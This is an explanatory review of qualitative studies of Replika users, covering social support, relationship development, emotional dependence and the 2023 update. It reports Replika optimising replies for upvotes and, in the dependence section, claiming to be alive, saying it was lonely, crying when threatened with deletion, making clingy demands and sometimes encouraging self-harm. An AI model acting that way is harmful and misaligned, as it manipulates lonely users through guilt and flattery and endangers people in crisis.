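# Qualitative studies of Replika users: social support, relationships and emotional dependence

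## Replika and the methods used to study its users

Replika is a social chatbot, a program for company and conversation rather than for tasks. The San Francisco software company Luka released it in November 2017, and people have since used it as a friend, a romantic partner, a substitute therapist or an interactive diary. Much of what researchers believe about these users comes from three early studies. Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, categorized the kinds of help that users described. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021), in *My Chatbot Companion*, studied how a relationship with the program develops. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, examined harm to mental health and traced it to emotional dependence, an attachment that a user maintains even though it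 hurts them. All three studies are qualitative. Their evidence is what people wrote or said in their own words, and their results are mainly descriptions and categories. How far to trust those results depends on what the software was like at the time and on how researchers draw findings from users' comments.

Replika began as a memorial to Roman Mazurenko, who died in a car accident in 2015. His best friend, Eugenia Kuyda, who ran Luka, collected the text messages he had sent to friends and family and turned them into a chatbot that they could talk to, according to Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*. Her earlier bots, one for restaurant tips and one for the weather, had failed. The Mazurenko chatbot attracted strangers, according to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, and Luka went on to make a version in which anyone could create a companion. The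 name Replika comes from the idea that the program could become a kind of copy of its user. It first became available in 2016, a year before its official launch, according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Skjuve worked.

A new user gives the companion a name and a gender and then talks to it, mostly by text message. By 2022, users could also design its appearance and view it through the phone's camera as a figure standing in the room, according to *Replika in the Metaverse* (McStay, 2022). Some replies came from scripts, including conversation trees, which are branching sequences of questions about the user's life, tastes and memories. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2021 clinical psychologists from UC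 Berkeley had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, which grew into a library of 10,000 phrases, and that keywords about suicide, depression or abuse triggered a referral to a crisis line. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, generated the other replies. Users could vote messages up or down, and before sending a reply the app used another model to estimate which one was most likely to earn an upvote, which favoured messages that people like but that are not always good for them.

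McStay reports that Luka used OpenAI's GPT-3 for Replika, then replaced it with a smaller model of its own because GPT-3 gave the company too little control. OpenAI released GPT-3 only in 2020, so the users Ta's and Skjuve's teams reached in spring 2019 were talking to a more primitive system.

Luka mainly advertised Replika as a companion that would not judge and would always be there. In the period of Ta's study, the company promised a "safe, judgement-free space", and its website told anyone feeling down or anxious that "your Replika is here for you – 24/7". In the App Store text that Laestadius and colleagues quote from 2022, Luka also named depression and anxiety as reasons to use the app and told readers that Replika "genuinely cares about you". This advertising makes user comments harder to interpret. When a reviewer praises the absence of judgment, a researcher who has only the review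 cannot tell whether the reviewer is describing an experience or repeating the advertising.

### A program that kept changing

At its launch, Replika looked much like a therapy app, with a cute egg for an avatar. In spring 2019 it was still largely free. Soon after, Luka let users choose at the start whether the relationship would be "open", a friendship or a romance. Skjuve tried this in front of SINTEF's reporter, and one of the first messages from her new partner, Antoine, was a compliment on the name she had picked, with a row of hearts.

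Luka then made the app more immersive and more focused on mental health. It added therapy scripts, which some users resented because they interrupted a friendship, and by 2022 it offered coaching on grief, body image and difficult emotions. Users reported that in late 2020 the company also moved many free features into Replika Pro, the paid subscription. By 2022 only the "friend" status was free, and users had to pay for a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Laestadius and colleagues point out that Ta's and Skjuve's data predate Pro and the turn to mental health. Their own data run to April 2021 and cover these changes. Changes in the product may therefore explain some of the difference between the mild picture in the earlier studies and the darker one in theirs. Luka removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after all three teams had finished collecting data.

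Replika's user base grew throughout, though the published counts measure different things. Ta and colleagues cited more than a million downloads, McStay and Laestadius's team both give over 10 million users for 2022, and Maples and colleagues wrote of almost 25 million in early 2024. Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, reported company figures of 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers in July 2023. Registered-user totals are cumulative and may still include people who tried the app for one evening in 2018. For 2026, MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) gives over 30 million, a figure the company had already announced in August 2024, while Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, gives more than 42 million registered users.

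In 2026, Replika is a text, voice and video companion with long-term memory. According to its *Press & Research* page, the company, led by Dmytro Klochko since 2025, has "rebuilt Replika from the ground up". The listing *Replika AI Companion*, checked in December 2026, shows that the cheapest paid plan is $79.99 a year, after about 100 free messages. On the Replika website, Klochko now says the aim is to help users "flourish in real life", with nudges to contact people they know.

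### From a comment to a finding

In thematic analysis, researchers label passages of text and group the labels, called codes, into recurring themes. Ta's and Skjuve's teams both followed the version that Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006. The analyst reads the data until it is familiar, codes it, groups the codes into candidate themes, checks those themes against the data, defines and names them, and writes up the results.

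Take an invented comment from someone who works nights:

> I get home at four and everyone I know is asleep, so I talk to Max. I tell him things I'd never tell my sister. Last weekend I didn't open the app and felt awful, like he'd been sitting there waiting for me.

Ta and colleagues worked "top down", using a scheme they had chosen in advance. It came from the psychologists Cutrona and Suhr, who in 1992 divided social support, the help people receive through relationships, into five kinds: companionship (a sense of belonging), emotional support (care, love, sympathy), appraisal (feedback on one's abilities and worth), informational support (facts and advice) and tangible support (goods and services). A coder using this scheme would split the comment into parts. The coder would give the sentence about getting home at four a code such as "available when people are not" and place it under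 companionship. The coder would label the remark about the sister "disclosing what one hides from others", group it with similar codes in a subtheme of trust, and place that subtheme under emotional support.

A user's guilt towards Replika is not a kind of support, so a coder using a ready-made scheme of support types has to leave it out or add a category. Ta's team added one for negative experiences when they found material that fitted nowhere else. Such a scheme can be extended, but it still determines what the coder looks for.

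In grounded theory, the researcher builds an explanation from the data by repeated coding and comparison, without a fixed scheme. The coder would label each incident in the same comment by what is happening in it, usually with a verb: "turning to Max when alone", "telling Max secrets", "feeling guilty for staying away", "imagining Max waiting". The researcher then compares these incidents with other users' accounts. If another user apologises to the chatbot after a holiday, and a third cannot bring themselves to delete it, a broader code such as "looking after the chatbot's feelings" might cover all three cases. If a fourth user stays away for a month and feels nothing, the researcher has to ask what is different about that person. Throughout, the researcher writes notes, called memos, on how the codes relate, and eventually identifies one core category that connects the others. The guilt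 that did not fit the support scheme could well become that category.

The Laestadius study used a similar process. Two of the researchers coded 90 Reddit posts incident by incident and drew up more general codes from them, such as "Missing Replika" and "Replika making threats". One of them then coded all 736 posts in the collection, while the team met weekly to discuss batches of 20 that two colleagues had also coded independently. They ended with more than 70 codes and a core category, emotional dependence, which came partly from research on human couples. The team borrowed the term because it includes role-taking, or adopting the partner's supposed point of view and attending to its supposed needs, which existing measures of dependence on technology did not cover.

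Reddit posts also limit researchers in a way that interviews do not. Grounded theorists normally question more people about a category as it emerges, but Laestadius and colleagues did not question the people whose posts they studied, and each post captures only a single moment. They say that for this reason their data do not allow a model of how dependence develops over time.

Since both methods rest on judgment, teams check their coders against each other. Ta's group gave its definitions to two research associates, who coded the reviews independently, and the group discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus. Maples and colleagues, who had open answers from 1,006 student users, cut their scheme from 100 codes to 50 and then to 30, and added three more after 400 responses. They retested the 21 codes they reported with another 35 participants, and agreement was above 80% on each.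 High agreement shows that different people read the same text in the same way, but not whether the text came from typical users.

### What a qualitative sample can show

One clear account of a user feeling guilty about leaving a chatbot alone is enough to establish that such guilt occurs, unless the account is invented (Ta and colleagues acknowledge that some app reviews may be fake). Accounts also show how users understand the feeling. Some believe the program suffers, and others feel guilty even though they know it does not. A questionnaire might well have missed this because its designers would not have thought to ask about it.

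How common the experience appears depends on whom the researchers sampled. Skjuve recruited through online media such as Facebook pages for Replika users, and held telephone interviews with the eleven men and seven women who responded. Their average age was 36. Her doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), describes these interviews as retrospective and the interviewees as people in established relationships with the chatbot, so the sample excluded anyone who deleted the app after a week. Laestadius's team searched the Reddit forum r/Replika for posts with words such as "lonely", "therapist" or "suicidal". The forum's 36,800 members in late 2021 were well under one percent of the app's users, and the search would miss contented users who did not write about mental health.

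Ta's team downloaded 4,434 written reviews of Replika from Google Play and kept the 1,854 that mentioned at least one kind of support. Companionship came up in 1,429 of them, which is 77% of the reviews they kept and 32% of the reviews they downloaded. Neither figure is the share of Replika users who find companionship in the app, because most users never write a review and a reviewer may find companionship without mentioning it.

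The frequency of reported bad experiences also varies with the study's method. They appear in about 5% of Ta's selected reviews and about 37% of the posts that Laestadius's team analysed. The software had changed between the two studies, but Ta's team had filtered for support and Laestadius's for words about mental illness, and those filters could produce a gap of that size even with the same users. Negative experiences did not appear as a theme in Ta's separate survey of 66 people, where one of the two questions analysed was what respondents *liked* about their Replika.

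To estimate a prevalence rate, the share of all users who have had a particular experience, researchers need to ask the same question of everyone in a sample that represents all users. A large sample alone is not enough. Maples and colleagues emailed randomly chosen people from a list of app users, but accepted only adult students who had used Replika for over a month, and they too warn of selection bias.

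Causes are even harder to establish. If the night worker reports being less lonely since Max arrived, Max may not be the reason. People tend to download such an app at a low point, and low points often pass. The worker may also have changed shifts or made a friend in the same month, and users who got worse may have quit without leaving a comment. The comment alone isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, because it offers no comparison with a similar person who doesn't use the app. The worker's belief about the cause is still useful evidence of how users understand the app, but testing that belief requires a comparison group, preferably one that researchers assign at random.

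| Study | Source of data | Sample | Dates of collection | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ta and colleagues, reviews | Google Play reviews that mention social support | 1,854 of 4,434 reviews | Analysis from autumn 2018 to spring 2019 | Thematic analysis with a ready-made scheme |
| Ta and colleagues, survey | Open-ended online questionnaire | 66 users | Spring 2019 | Thematic analysis with the same scheme |
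| Skjuve and colleagues | Telephone interviews | 18 users in established relationships with Replika | Spring 2019 | Thematic analysis |
| Laestadius and colleagues | r/Replika posts with mental-health keywords | 582 posts from 500 usernames | Posts from June 2017 to April 2021 | Grounded theory |

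## What support users described and how their relationships developed

Most earlier research on support from chatbots concerned illness or severe stress. Ta and colleagues studied everyday support instead, because people rely on it when something worse happens. They sorted users' comments into the five kinds of support in Cutrona and Suhr's scheme. One comment could count under several kinds, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

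| Kind of support | Meaning | Example | Reviews (of 1,854) | Survey (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | A sense of belonging | Talking to Replika when "all your friends are busy" | 1,429 (77.1%) | 43 (65.2%) |
| Emotional | Care, love, sympathy | "It always gives me compliments and cheers me up" | 827 (44.6%) | 32 (48.5%) |
| Informational | Facts and advice | Replika offers an anxious user a breathing exercise | 289 (15.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |
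| Appraisal | Feedback on abilities and worth | Questions that make a user "think about who you are" | 172 (9.3%) | 13 (19.7%) |
| Tangible | Goods and services | A neighbour lends money or drives someone to hospital | None | None |

Users linked companionship to the app's constant availability and to conversation that seemed attentive. Some found emotional support in telling Replika things they would hide from people, while others simply enjoyed its compliments and its questions about how they were. Nobody reported tangible support, as would be expected with a program that can only send messages.

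The boundaries between the kinds of support are loose. The team classed a review in which Replika called the user pretty as emotional support, although a compliment on someone's looks is also an appraisal. It classed practising English as appraisal support, which by definition requires feedback on one's skills. The reviewer in the breathing-exercise example declined the exercise because they already felt fine. That review is evidence that the app offered advice and that the reviewer liked the offer, but not that the advice works.

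### How the selection of reviews shaped the counts

The team's percentages cover only the reviews that mentioned support. Of all 4,434 reviews, 32% mentioned companionship, 19% emotional support, 7% informational support and 4% appraisal support, while 2,580 (58%) mentioned no support.

The same correction doesn't work for complaints, because the team counted negative experiences only in the reviews it kept, where it found them in 100 (5.4%). The share across the whole collection could be anywhere from 2.3%, if none of the reviews it set aside contained a complaint, to 60%, if all of them did. The 5.4% is probably too low, since a user who writes only to say that the app repeats itself has no reason to mention support.

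Some of the complaints that remained after filtering were that Replika seemed too human. After one reviewer's Replika said it liked them, they wrote that it "felt very real and really freaked me out". Other reviewers complained of repetitive or nonsensical messages, and one suspected that every Replika told the same story about living in a cloud.

For the second part of the study, Ta's team recruited 66 unpaid users through sites such as Facebook and Reddit. Their average age was about 33, just over half were men and most came from the United States. The team analysed answers to two questions, which were what people liked about interacting with their Replika and whether it had affected them. The team had kept the questions general to avoid steering people towards the subject of support, but neither covered what people disliked.

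Of the 66 survey respondents, 23 (34.8%) said that Replika had had no impact or that they were unsure, even though they were interested enough in the app to fill in an unpaid survey about it. The team merged each person's two answers, so someone who enjoyed the conversations could be counted under both companionship and "no impact". A star rating or a warm review doesn't show whether the app changed a user or the user only enjoyed its company. The impact question may also explain why appraisal support was twice as common in the survey as in the reviews. The answers that the paper prints under that heading describe personal change, such as a 48-year-old woman who now dared to drive in town traffic.

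Ta and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They warn that happy users may have been more willing to write, and that they did not know how long reviewers had used the app. Without chat logs, they couldn't tell whether the nonsensical messages came from the first days of use or from later faults. They suggest that complaints were absent from the survey because of its wording, because different people answered, or because updates had fixed the app. They also say that their data cannot show whether a chatbot's support is better or worse than a person's. They claim as a strength that the same four kinds of support appeared in both parts, which they treat as validation, but this is less convincing because they coded both parts with the same ready-made scheme, which makes such agreement likely.

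They also suggest that users trust Replika because they know it is not human, which makes them more willing to confide in it since a program won't judge them or retaliate. Their data can't test this, because the study had no group of users who thought they were talking to a person. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports a later experiment that did include such a group. Participants disclosed more, and felt more emotionally supported, when the researchers led them to believe that the chatbot was human. This makes the explanation doubtful as a general rule, but it doesn't refute what Replika users say about themselves, since people who choose a companion app may be exactly those who find a machine easier to talk to.

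The ranking of the kinds of support may also reflect when users were studied. In 2018 and 2019, Replika could chat but offered little practical help. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviews with 30. Replika's users still leaned towards companionship and ChatGPT's towards practical tasks, but people on both systems moved easily between the two. A user who asks for help with a difficult email and ends up talking about its recipient gets informational and emotional support in one conversation.

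### Social penetration theory and the first interviews

Skjuve's team used social penetration theory to explain how someone goes from downloading an app to confiding in it. Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published the theory in 1973 to explain how relationships between people deepen. Self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal things about oneself, drives this process and has two dimensions, breadth and depth. *Tailored to you* (2026) defines breadth as the range of topics, the detail within each and the time spent on them, and depth as how intimate the information seems.

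Researchers who code conversations often divide self-disclosure into three layers of depth. The outer layer contains biographical facts such as age, the middle layer contains opinions and values, and the core contains needs, fears and sources of shame. People disclose more personal things as long as the rewards seem greater than the drawbacks. Someone who mentions a divorce to a new colleague and gets a kind reply, perhaps along with something personal in return, has a reason to say more next time. If the colleague responds with an awkward silence, they return to small talk. The order of disclosure also matters. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) cites a 1997 experiment in which participants became closer by answering increasingly personal questions, an effect that small talk does not match.

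In *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) applied social penetration theory to their 18 interviews. The relationships typically began out of curiosity and were superficial at first. They soon moved into emotional exploration, as users trusted the chatbot more and told it more about themselves. Once the relationship settled, users might talk to Replika less often, but the relationship still mattered to them emotionally and socially. They described Replika as accepting, understanding and non-judgmental, and felt that the relationship was good for them.

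The fall in contact could mean that these users' relationships had become stable, much as old friends may go weeks without a call. It could equally mean that they had lost interest, which is how a company that measured attachment by minutes of use would read it.

The stages are based on interviews with established users only, all of whom had already reached the final stage. Their accounts might accurately describe how their relationships with Replika developed, but they can't show how often early use leads to an established relationship. The interviewees were also looking back, and people tend to remember a gradual or erratic process as more orderly than it was.

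The team found that disclosure depended on trust, which had a practical and an affective basis. In research on human relationships, practical trust usually means confidence that the other party is reliable and competent, and affective trust means a feeling that the other party cares and means well. A Replika user could have one without the other, for instance by feeling sure of the companion's goodwill while doubting that the app will keep a secret. In later interviews for *My AI Friend* (2022), by Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, one participant expressed affective trust when he said he trusted his Replika because "she doesn't have any bad intentions".

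Mutual disclosure fits less well. When one person confides in another, the other usually confides something in return, and both take a risk. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share and risks nothing by sharing. Replika instead produces what Laestadius and colleagues call its own supposed concerns and hopes, which encourage users to disclose more. Some users experience this as an exchange. One told Brandtzaeg and colleagues that the friendship was "pretty equal", since Replika reached out when it felt lonely and she did the same when she was down. Most of the 19 interviewees in that study used words like "us" and "each other", yet most also said that the friendship revolved around them. Nearly all mentioned a lack of similarity, including that Replika forgot earlier conversations or had no experiences of its own to share.

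In her doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development*, Skjuve concludes that the theory mostly holds but needs adapting, possibly by accepting that disclosure need not be mutual and by dividing trust into practical and affective parts. The first change would weaken the theory considerably, leaving the claim that users feel closer to Replika as they tell it more. Interviews cannot easily establish whether the disclosure or the closeness comes first, since people also tell more to someone they already feel close to.

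### Following new users for twelve weeks

Skjuve's team dealt with part of the hindsight problem by recruiting 25 people who had only recently begun using Replika and interviewing them over 12 weeks. Relationships formed gradually and mostly as the theory predicts, but their paths varied much more than the first study had suggested. People began confiding in Replika at different points, and their relationships also developed differently afterward. Skjuve's thesis attributes these differences to rewards, such as greater self-reflection, and to drawbacks, such as technical limits and instability. Faults and unpredictable events could stall or end a relationship.

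The first study could not have recorded how these relationships ended. In December 2020 and January 2021, Brandtzaeg and colleagues interviewed 19 members of this same group, choosing people who had earlier called Replika a friend. Five of the 19 no longer had an active friendship with it. The sample was too small and selective to give a dropout rate for Replika users in general, but it does show that friendship does not always lead to a stable phase.

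Twenty-eight people in the group also answered a questionnaire every two weeks. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* (2023) reports that their conversations ranged from emotional problems to daily routines, but that this range could shrink as the relationship matured. The depth of their conversations developed in at least four ways. Participants could also experience talk about their day, or make-believe, as personal. This complicates the three-layer scheme, because a coder would put "I had soup for lunch" in the outer layer, though it may feel intimate to someone whom nobody else asks about lunch.

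The interviews, the questionnaires and *My AI Friend* drew on overlapping sets of participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would have been. All the participants used Replika as it was in 2020, when it ran on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Luka has since worked on the forgetfulness that bothered them, and these studies cannot show how many of the stalled relationships would have continued if Replika had had a better memory.

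### Why Mitsuku's users made no friends

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2021 study. They asked 118 people to talk to Mitsuku, a prize-winning social chatbot now called Kuki, seven times over three weeks. Participants enjoyed the first conversation, but their enthusiasm faded with each further one, and friendship did not develop. Van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, describes what went wrong. Mitsuku repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats, gave some incomprehensible answers, seemed to lack humour and empathy, and kept reminding people that it was a robot.

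*I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) coded transcripts of all seven conversations that 60 randomly chosen participants had with the chatbot Mitsuku. Disclosures made up 25% of what participants wrote and 23% of what Mitsuku wrote. Participants' disclosures were more intimate, averaging 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 3 against 1.20 for Mitsuku's, and participants more often answered a disclosure or question with one of their own. Questions made up 28% of what Mitsuku wrote and 21% of what participants wrote, and the more it asked, the more participants disclosed. Mitsuku's own disclosures fell from 28% of its messages in the first conversation to 20% in the last.

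Participants' self-disclosure to Mitsuku did not change significantly over the three weeks, even though they lost interest in the chatbot. So answering a chatbot's questions is not enough to create closeness, at least when the answers stay fairly shallow and the chatbot reveals little in return. The result fits the original social penetration theory, which includes mutual disclosure, better than the version adapted for Replika, which leaves it out.

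Brandtzaeg and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own findings to differences in the sample and the software. They had interviewed people who sought out Replika and became attached to it, while the Tilburg participants, mostly students, talked to an assigned chatbot on a schedule. Brandtzaeg's team adds that those participants had almost no experience with chatbots, but the 60 participants in the transcript study reported above-average experience, mainly with customer service bots. The contact was also brief, with conversations of at least five minutes each and a minimum total of 35 minutes, and few people would expect to form a friendship in that time.

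*Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024) attributes the contradiction partly to averaging. If a few participants grow attached while most get bored, the group's average falls and hides the attachments. Interviews with established users, in contrast, miss the people who got bored and left. The thesis therefore follows 11 people individually as they use a chatbot built on GPT-4.

### Faster attachment with newer software

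In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters. Then 110 of them, whose chat records confirmed that they were regular users, were assigned a new chatbot, Study Bot, and talked to it once a week for four weeks. It ran on GPT-4.1, had access to its earlier chats with each person, and had no designed personality or appearance. After each session, participants rated it on the 22 measures they had already used for their own companion.

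In the first week, participants rated Study Bot fairly close to their own companions. The researchers interpret this as a carry-over effect, in which users brought their habits and expectations to the new program. In the second week the gap widened significantly on 16 of the 22 measures, a slump similar to Mitsuku's. It narrowed from the third week, and the team counts 16 measures as converging, but in the fourth week participants still rated the intensity of their relationship with Study Bot about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The team forecasts that the ratings would match after two to four more sessions, which extrapolates beyond the data.

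Participants rated depth of disclosure about one point lower with Study Bot than with their own companion in the first two weeks, and about half a point lower in the fourth week. This change is in the direction that social penetration theory predicts, though the team does not count depth of disclosure among the measures that converged.

Dropout may explain some of the recovery. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and Hwang and colleagues say that those less engaged with the bot were more likely to leave, which may exaggerate the effects. Study Bot was also less neutral than the label "generic" suggests, since its instructions began by telling it that it was an AI companion. Every participant already had such a companion, so the study offers little evidence about how newcomers would respond. Still, its results make it hard to argue from the Mitsuku findings that people cannot bond with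 a chatbot that researchers assign to them.

The study also raises doubts about whether disclosure is the main driver of attachment. When Hwang's team analysed its measures together, engagement consistently predicted attachment and psychological dependence, while the effects of disclosure were not consistent across the four weeks. The researchers suggest that regular interaction may deepen a bond even if the user never reveals anything very personal. However, their definition of engagement includes "mutual information disclosure", so the two are hard to separate. The data are also correlational, so users may have engaged more because they felt attached.

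## Emotional dependence and the harms linked to it

Attachment to a chatbot need not be a problem. The users whom Skjuve's team interviewed felt close to Replika and thought the relationship was good for them. Laestadius and colleagues found that other users kept returning to Replika even though they said it was hurting them, and the researchers called this emotional dependence. In research on couples, the term means an excessive and dysfunctional attachment to a partner, which psychologists have linked to depression, anxiety, obsessive thinking and difficulty tolerating loneliness.

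Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users, most of whom they had contacted through Reddit, for their 2022 pilot study, *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why a frightened child runs to a parent, calms down and then goes off to play again. Some of the adults interviewed behaved similarly with Replika. They kept the app open while they worked and turned to it when they were anxious, and a few said it had encouraged them to be more open with friends. Nine of the 14 reported some degree of attachment.

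How much someone used Replika was a poor guide to how attached they were. One man had chatted with his two Replikas enough to bring them to levels 43 and 37, but felt no connection with either because they were "merely programs". Another participant showed signs of addiction and said that the time he spent with his chatbot had harmed his real life. Xie and Pentina warned that attachment could turn into addiction, but could not determine how from a single case. A follow-up, *Friend, mentor, lover* (Xie, Pentina and Hancock, 2023), tested a model in which engagement with a chatbot leads to both a relationship and dependence.

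Dependence on technology, as researchers measure it for social media or the internet, also means continuing to use it despite harm. But people who depend on social media don't usually worry that the app will miss them. In couples, a dependent partner puts the other person's needs ahead of their own and wants to be the centre of that person's attention. Laestadius and colleagues saw Replika users take on the same role in their posts. One user feared becoming "addicted", as someone might with any app, but also believed that Replika was loving and always wanted their attention, felt guilty for not talking to her enough, and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting.

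Users could feel this way without thinking that Replika was human. One wrote of their Replika that "she's not real", but also that they "really" loved each other. *She's Like a Person but Better* reports that users of Replika and ChatGPT in 2025 also formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had real human qualities. Such users already know that they are talking to software, so reminding them may do little about the guilt.

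Role-taking distinguishes emotional dependence from other dependence on technology, but it also occurs in ordinary attachment. Many of Xie and Pentina's 14 interviewees felt responsible for their chatbot's mood and cheered it up when it seemed sad, and most of the 14 were satisfied with the app. People do the same for friends and pets. Attachment becomes dependence when the user continues the relationship even though it hurts them.

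### What users wrote on Reddit

Laestadius and colleagues searched for mental-health keywords and found 736 usable posts, but 154 were unrelated to mental health. Of the remaining 582 posts, 218 described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones. Some described both, so at least 220, more than a third, described neither.

According to the team, dependence starts with people who lack support. Many users had come to Replika because they were lonely, anxious, depressed or suicidal, and some had nobody else to turn to. From early 2020, some also named the pandemic as a reason. Replika then gave them support that helped at least partly. Several suicidal users wrote that talking to it had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Users valued Replika's company, and few credited its mental-health tools. One user role-played hikes and dinners with Replika and felt valued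 in a life they otherwise found "miserable".

The explanation also relies on Replika's apparent need for its users, since many people find an app helpful without worrying about its feelings. Replika made up backstories about its family, health and past relationships. It described itself as "alive", and might answer "I might be" when asked whether it was sentient. It also told users that it was lonely and had missed them. Such messages made people feel wanted and gave them a reason to come back, so as not to hurt it. One user told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". They deleted it, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

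The team describes three ways dependence led to harm. One was Replika's bad replies to people in distress. It changed the subject, called a user in crisis "boring", and in the worst cases encouraged people to hurt themselves. Some users found these exchanges funny. Another user, who was close to self-harm, had no "real people" to talk to and "needed" Replika to help, but its replies made things worse.

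Other users found Replika's demands exhausting. They called it "clingy" and "toxic" and compared it to an abusive partner. Some Replikas claimed to be depressed or in despair, and their users tried to comfort them. Many users thought the chatbot mirrored whoever talked to it, so some blamed themselves. One felt "extreme guilt" for having raised a depressed Replika, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

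Luka also caused distress by changing the product. After it added more therapy scripts, one user felt they had lost a "friend" who had made them less lonely. Distraught posts increased after every major update. One user who hadn't heard about an update concluded that "even their Replika" hated them. The greatest disruption came in late 2020, when Luka moved features to the paid Pro version. Several users who couldn't afford it wrote that they were struggling, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

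The paper's title, *Too human and not human enough*, refers to these harms. Replika was too human because it was so demanding and emotional, and not human enough because it replied badly to people in distress and its company, Luka, could alter it at will. The researchers think Luka could fix some of this, since a chatbot has no needs and doesn't have to claim any. They are less sure that Luka could remove the risk of dependence and keep the benefits, because less humanlike chatbots such as Mitsuku seem to bring neither the benefits nor the harms.

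### Problems with the argument

The search terms alone could explain much of this picture, because they missed contented users who never mentioned mental health. They did include people who wrote that Replika had helped with their depression, which partly explains the 144 positive posts. Ta's filter had the opposite bias because it removed users who only complained, so comparing the two results can't show whether Replika does more good than harm.

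Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, found a different mix of posts by searching similar Reddit forums about companion apps, including r/Replika, for affectionate phrases such as "I love", "soulmate" and "bond with". Among 2,500 posts about the user's own chatbot, 33% expressed positive emotion, 18% negative emotion and 16% a mixture. These results don't refute the earlier findings, because the study covers several apps and the three language models used to code the posts classified emotion, not harm.

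The posts also can't show that events happened in the order the explanation proposes, from unmet needs to support, attachment, dependence and then harm. The 582 posts came from 500 usernames, so at least 418 usernames contributed only one post each. If a user describes both depression and preoccupation with Replika in the same post, either could have come first.

The definition causes a deeper problem. If emotional dependence means staying in a relationship that hurts, every dependent user is suffering by definition, so finding harm among them can't show that dependence caused it. To test that, researchers would have to measure dependence without mentioning harm, then see whether people with high scores fare worse later. The team plausibly argues that a casual user might have quit when Replika became abusive, but the study has no comparison group of casual users. The team also sometimes infers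 dependence from very little, such as one user's remark about having been looking for a girlfriend.

Some of the harms don't require dependence. A message that encourages self-harm is dangerous to anyone in crisis, including someone who has just downloaded the app. Grief over a lost companion is a normal result of attachment and doesn't show that the attachment was dysfunctional.

Laestadius and colleagues stress that not all users become dependent and that people who post on r/Replika may differ from the average user. They also admit that their search may have missed newer slang. They ask for larger samples from several sources to establish how common the harms and benefits are. They want others to weigh the harm against what Replika offers people who have no alternative, and they report that some users felt it had improved their social skills.

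### The 2023 update and other disruptions

The effects of a company's decision are easier to study than the slow growth of dependence, because the change reaches users on a known date, regardless of their prior mental health. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

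In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the reaction. They criticized earlier research on dependence, including the Laestadius study, as "purely anecdotal", partly because people with mental-health problems may be more likely to choose such apps. They compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. They found no similar shift towards negative posts in the same period of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

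Even after the update, fewer than 1% of posts mentioned mental health. About five times as many, 321, mentioned a refund. The number of posts per day had quadrupled, so the share mentioning mental health could have risen because upset people came to the forum to say so. The figures also leave out users who didn't post.

De Freitas and colleagues accept that the Reddit comparison can't establish cause, and added an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold towards them scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, against 8 for people who imagined no change. An option to return to the old companion lowered the score to 39. Because the experiment assigned people at random and the forum posts concern a real loss, together they make a good case that a company can hurt its users by changing a companion. They don't show that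 dependence is the reason, because the researchers didn't measure whether the most upset people were already staying in a relationship that harmed them.

Mendelson (2025), in *What It's Like To Date An AI Chatbot*, describes a survey by Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick of 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika. Many said the 2023 change had deeply affected them. One felt they had lost their chatbot and called it one of the most heartbreaking times of their life. Others became more devoted and said the episode had made them realize how real their feelings were. Users who stay with a partner that has started to reject them can look dependent to others, but they may be staying out of loyalty if they blame the company for the change. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* adds that anonymity may have made participants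 more open about a stigmatized subject, and that future research could use a more diverse group.

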